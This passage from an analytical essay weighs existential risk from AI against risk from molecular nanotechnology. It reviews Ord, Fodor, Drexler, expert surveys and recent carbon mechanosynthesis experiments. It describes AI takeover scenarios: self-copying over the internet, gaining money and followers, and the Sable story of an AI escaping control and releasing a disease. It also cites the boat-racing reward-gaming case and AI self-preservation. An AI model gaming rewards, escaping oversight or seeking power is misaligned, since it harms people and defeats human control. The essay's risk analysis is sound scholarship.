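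Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. We also cannot use it to rank existential risks, because it leaves out future generations, whose loss is the main reason for treating extinction as worse than other disasters. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Yudkowsky has moved much further from his old plan. Bostrom reports that in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it, and research into better AI algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, though presumably after a very long delay.

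### Which technology was likely to arrive first

Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI now seems to have the order wrong. Nobody has built an assembler, while AI has progressed rapidly. Biologists had worked for about fifty years on predicting the shapes of proteins, and by 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could do so for many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. In an interview with Reed (2026) recorded in June, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

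The order in which technologies arrive changes which disasters are possible, although arriving first does not make a technology more dangerous. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worried about people having nanofactories but no superintelligence to help manage them. If superintelligence comes first, that situation may never arise. The AI would either help control nanotechnology or be misaligned, in which case nanotechnology would be at most one of the tools it might use. Much of the risk that people once assigned to nanotechnology would then disappear or belong under AI.

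AI might also fall short of superintelligence but be good enough at chemistry and engineering to help people build nanofactories. It would then hasten the arms race without being able to prevent it. AI's lead over nanotechnology is a good reason to give it more attention now, but it does not rule out a later danger from nanotechnology.

### Ord's reasons, and Fodor's doubts

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord starts from the fact that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, not their strength or speed. If people built systems that surpassed them mentally, people could keep control only by making the systems obey or giving them the right values. Ord notes that researchers working on these problems find them very difficult. He also argues that an AI would not need robots to gain power. It could copy itself over the internet, get money, and persuade or pay people to act for it.

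Ord relied partly on a 2016 survey of leading machine-learning researchers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2061. Half thought there was at least a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Ord himself put the chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century at about 1 in 2. He put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10, so he was in effect assuming about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived.

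Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. In a 2020 review, James Fodor argued that Ord's estimate was much too high. One of his main complaints was that Ord had done too little to show how an AI would use its intelligence to gain control over the world. Ord had pointed to dictators who gained power by influencing other people, but they were humans working through human institutions, and an AI might find it much harder to win followers.

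Recent progress in AI has weakened one possible reason for a low estimate, the doubt that very capable AI would arrive this century. It has not answered Fodor's question about power, because solving a hard scientific problem does not show that a system could take over a government or defeat an army.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI failed, poverty, global health and climate change might deserve relatively more attention. It cites Ord and the 2008 survey for the view that AI is the leading existential risk of this century. The survey only weakly supports that view, because its participants rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. However, doubts about AI would not by themselves put nanotechnology back at the top, because the argument for nanotechnology risk also has gaps.

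### Drexler's objection

Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, turned to AI research at FHI and later moved to RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. He already had some connection to the field, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people should rethink how superintelligence is likely to emerge and work. Early discussions had extrapolated from human thinking because there was little advanced AI to study, but by 2018 there were many real systems to learn from.

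His 2019 report with the same title develops an alternative, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, could become far better than any human translator without having plans for the world. Other services could design and test new services, so AI research could speed itself up without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence without a single agent that has its own aims.

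In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler adds that people expect intelligent things to want to survive because every intelligent creature they know evolved. Developers instead select AI systems for how well they do tasks. A system can still learn to behave as if it wants to preserve itself, but Drexler does not think we should expect this by default.

Drexler's argument about AI resembles his answer to grey goo. He replaces an independent agent with services that people direct, just as he replaced a free-living replicator with a factory that needs supplies and instructions. In both cases somebody could still build the dangerous version on purpose, and rival states could still misuse the safe version. If Drexler is right about AI, it is dangerous in much the same way as nanotechnology, because it would give people enormous productive and military power. That would remove much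 of the reason for thinking AI more likely than nanotechnology to cause extinction.

The main reply to Drexler is that customers want agents. A company saves more by handing a whole project to an AI than by directing every step, so developers have a reason to build systems that plan and act for long periods. Drexler can answer that even a long project has an end and a budget. But somebody must set and enforce those limits, and a company racing its competitors may not take the trouble, so developers may not build AI the way Drexler says they could.

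### Misaligned behaviour and expert forecasts

Researchers can now test real AI systems, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had only thought experiments when they first wrote about misaligned AI. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI trained to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored more points than human players usually did.

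This small example shows that an AI can become very good at earning its reward without doing what its makers intended, which Yudkowsky did not expect in the 1990s. It makes it harder to believe that good aims come automatically with intelligence, though it does not show that an AI would seek power or harm people.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023).

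AI researchers as a group were less worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, fourteen years earlier than in the survey Ord had used.

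Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 lies between the two risk figures. Both figures date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Even the researchers' date of 2047 is well within the hundred years his estimate covers.

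## Whether molecular machines can be built, and whether AI needs them to be dangerous

If nobody can ever build a nanofactory, the arms-race argument for fearing nanotechnology fails. The argument for fearing AI might still hold, because an AI could use other weapons, but Yudkowsky has often used molecular machines to illustrate it. Whether such machines can be built therefore matters to the ranking of both risks, but more to nanotechnology's.

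### Smalley and Drexler

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was the best-known opponent of the assembler. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised two problems, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and a machine that controlled each of them would need more manipulators than could fit, since manipulators are also made of atoms. The second was that an atom might bond to the manipulator carrying it and not come off. Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", a line the Foresight Institute later quoted in Drexler's defence.

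Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes the letter and the three replies that followed. Drexler wrote that assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. Enzymes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom, and so do ribosomes, which build the proteins in cells. An assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and their atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction.

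Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work only in water and cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things don't make steel, copper or silicon crystals, he argued, so a machine that relied on enzymes could not build a laser or a computer memory. In his view, a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

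Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than random motion in a liquid, would bring the molecules together, and they would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the molecules or the conditions, or build something else.

Smalley made his best point in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, he wrote, but mostly not the one you want, because the result depends on how many atoms move at once. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions could work reliably.

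Neither man settled that question. Drexler had no experimental demonstration and did not list the reactions a nanofactory would need. Smalley gave no calculation showing that the list had to be short. They were also partly discussing different machines, since Smalley kept asking about a self-copying "nanobot" while Drexler was describing a factory.

### The official reviews

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology for the British government. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants in a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. In their final report, in 2004, the two academies said they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, but they did not claim to have proved them impossible.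 Even if self-replicating nanorobots are impossible, a nanofactory might not be, because it need not be a self-replicating robot.

The US Congress asked for a review of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a way of manufacturing. The resulting National Academy of Sciences report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), also considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals. It identified no specific error in his calculations and accepted that they used established science, but it found the proposals hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something measurable.

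The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and with studies of "space elevators", which would need cables that nobody can yet make. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but no one has built a space elevator. Both reviews leave open the possibility that the technology could work, but neither gives much support to CRN's forecasts that it was coming soon.

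### Jones and Moriarty

Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty made more detailed objections. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, record a debate in Nottingham in which Jones addressed the argument that living cells prove molecular machines possible. He agreed that cells prove this, but said their machines are not the kind Drexler had in mind. They are floppy and depend on constant collisions with the water around them. Muscle, for example, works because these collisions make its molecules change shape. Drexler wanted stiff parts that would resist this motion, so biology is weaker evidence for his machines than it first seems.

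Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. Atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond clusters acquire a graphite-like coating, so a diamond gear might not keep its shape. Heat would make even stiff parts wobble. Where he could compare the two, simulations showed much more friction than Drexler had estimated. Drexler had also only sketched the motor. A nanofactory would need an extremely good vacuum inside, yet it would have to take in raw materials without letting in any water or oxygen. Jones also could not see how engineers would follow Drexler's preferred route from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones. In the comments, he said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would give $2 million for preliminary studies.

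Moriarty objected mainly to the first steps. In the comments on another of Jones's posts, *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, he wrote that Drexler had described gears and other machinery in detail but glossed over the reactions needed to make them. When Moriarty questioned one reaction, Drexler answered that engineers could choose another. This answer is reasonable once or twice, but Jones pointed out that every reaction they have to discard makes the machine less versatile.

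Moriarty rejected only part of the idea. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called Drexler's original choice of materials "careful and clever", but thought it was a mistake to claim that the method would extend to large objects in any material. This is only partly reassuring about the risk, because a factory limited to a few strong materials might still be able to make weapons.

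### What experimenters have built

Scientists have moved single atoms for decades. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, but those atoms only rested on a surface, and a solid machine needs strong chemical bonds. Scott and colleagues recount that in 1999 Ho and Lee at Cornell University picked up a carbon monoxide molecule and attached it to an iron atom, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. Ho and Lee used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by measuring the current between it and a very fine tip. Electric current also drove the reaction, so it was not purely mechanical.

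Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who built on Drexler's work, set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build diamond structures mechanically. They hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) found that almost all of the project's work was theoretical. In one early simulation, a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, although a later simulation gave much better results. Moriarty, who led the only experimental team, abandoned diamond after ten months. The relevant diamond surface is so hard to image that his team could not have told whether an attempt had worked. titotal concluded that this line of research was "fairly dead".

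It has since revived, on silicon. Freitas and Merkle have co-written, with others, a series of papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an early one, which introduced molecules that stand on a silicon surface and hold up a tiny carbon fragment for use in building.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used molecules of this general kind to build with carbon. They reversed the usual microscope arrangement, so that the moving probe is a flat silicon chip and tall molecules standing on the surface below serve as both fine tips and tools. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers prepare a spot on the chip, remove the iodine, line up the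 tool with the spot, and switch off the voltage. They then bring the tool and chip together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond forms. When they pull back, the carbon pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also added carbon pairs to pairs already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. All of this took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

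Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, show that Smalley's "sticky fingers" were a real problem that chemists can sometimes solve. On bare silicon, the carbon pair stayed behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The carbon's bond to the tool, which must break for the carbon to stay, is almost exactly as strong as its bond to the chip. Careful preparation of the surface raised the success rate to 93% in the other experiment. To remove silicon on purpose, the team replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which made the tool's bond stronger. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, including 100 at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

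So simple mechanical motion in a vacuum, without water or anything like an enzyme, can reliably produce a chosen reaction. Smalley's last letter suggested this would rarely happen. His "very, very short list" of such reactions is still short, though, and includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon.

These experiments are also a very long way from a factory. Cowie and colleagues' four-step sequence for making two neighbouring four-carbon chains had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, which gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. Even at 97% a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about 5% of the time unless somebody corrected the errors. The researchers can inspect each result, and Blue and colleagues have removed some stray atoms as a first form of error correction. But they work on one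 site at a time and need a fresh tool molecule for every carbon pair.

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler expected mechanical reactions to run at megahertz speeds. At a million reactions a second, one device placing two atoms at a time would need almost 800 million years to make a gram. Making a gram in a day would take about 300 billion devices working together without serious errors. Nobody has built a device that works at that speed, or one that can copy itself.

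### Proteins, DNA and the design bottleneck

When Open Philanthropy investigated the subject in 2015, Drexler and Jones thought that "soft" methods using biological molecules were more promising than moving atoms with a microscope. Moriarty preferred the microscope, which was also how the CBN results were produced. Soft methods have produced working devices too. By 2006, researchers had added a chemical switch to a natural motor protein, so that zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again. titotal describes DNA strands that fold into boxes and flasks, and a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice. More recently, researchers have designed protein rotors that fit around protein axles and have built rotary motors out of DNA, but none of these devices is a general-purpose factory.

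Drexler now argues that AI has removed the design bottleneck that held back this route. He has a good case when it comes to proteins. Designing a protein that would fold into a chosen shape used to be very hard, and AI has made it much easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized work on protein design and AlphaFold.

But design was not the only bottleneck. Moriarty's diamond experiments stopped because of imaging problems, which a better tool design would not have fixed. CBN's improved tool began with a fairly simple idea about bond strengths, but chemists then had to make the molecule and test it. Better protein design also leaves open Jones's question of how to get from wet machines to dry ones. AI may well suggest better experiments and help to interpret them, and it could eventually run automated laboratories. For now, it has removed a bottleneck at the start of Drexler's route,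 but other obstacles to a nanofactory remain.

### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky, who had once feared that humans would fight a war with nanotechnology, later made molecular machines his standard example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagined it making "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of something much stronger than living tissue. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better that humans have not thought of.

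titotal examined that lower bound and doubted that it was one. Accurate simulations of chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and they still rely on approximations. Experiments need equipment, deliveries, clean samples and a lot of time spent finding out what went wrong. An AI could not use nanotechnology to speed up this work before it had invented nanotechnology. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all, and that people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping an AI that tried to develop it.

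titotal's claim that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard is now out of date, because CBN has since done it hundreds of times, although on silicon. The estimate also left out an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, which is the scenario Yudkowsky worries about most. The practical obstacles still give good reason to doubt that even a very intelligent system could go from today's experiments to a self-copying machine in a few weeks, but less reason to doubt that it could do so in ten years with many laboratories and willing human helpers.

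Yudkowsky's first general reply to such doubts is that bacteria already copy themselves using sunlight and common materials, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Weak forces hold much of a cell's machinery in shape, so an engineer could in principle use stronger bonds. Jones's point about floppy machines counts against this, because some of that apparent weakness is part of how the machinery works. Yudkowsky's second reply is that someone could engineer dangerous living things without using diamond.

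His other reply is that the danger does not depend on any one weapon. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and tell a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes from its company's control, gains money and influence, and releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI. Advanced molecular machines appear only after people have already lost. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and expect that a real takeover would go differently.

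The chess comparison assumes that the AI has enough pieces. A brilliant player with only a king can still lose. Fodor questions this assumption when he asks how an AI would turn intelligence into power. If critics show that an advocate's favourite example would not work, the advocate should become a little less confident, even if other examples remain.

Still, an AI could be very dangerous without inventing a new kind of weapon, because nuclear weapons and diseases that can cause pandemics already exist. Molecular machines would make an attack easier, since they might reach survivors whom other weapons would miss and could replace the human workers who keep power stations and chip factories running. Without them, an AI that wanted to survive would probably have to wait until it had enough robots to do that work. People would still be in danger, but they might have more time to stop the AI.

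### Two ways of counting

Even people who agreed about all of this could rank the two risks differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes 6 percentage points of extinction risk. Of those, 4 come from AI killing people with nanomachines and 2 from AI killing them by other means. Humans using nanotechnology cause 1 more point.

| Who decides to use the weapon | Nanomachines | Other weapons | Total |
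|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Humans | 1 | not counted here | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 7 |

AI leads nanotechnology by 6 points to 1 when the estimates are grouped by who decides, but nanotechnology leads by 5 to 2 when the same estimates are grouped by weapon. The total is 7 points, because the 4 points for cases where AI decides and nanotechnology is the weapon are included in both AI's 6 and nanotechnology's 5.

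If nanomachines turn out to be impossible, the 1 point from humans disappears. The AI's 6 points would remain if it could always find another weapon and fall to 2 if it never could, so AI leads in both cases.

An effective ban on nanofactories would have the same effect. It would remove 5 points if the AI had no substitute for nanomachines, but only 1 point if it always had a substitute. Preventing misaligned AI would remove all 6 of AI's points if misalignment caused them all. Any points that came from an AI carrying out its owners' orders would belong in the other row, because a human would have made the decision.
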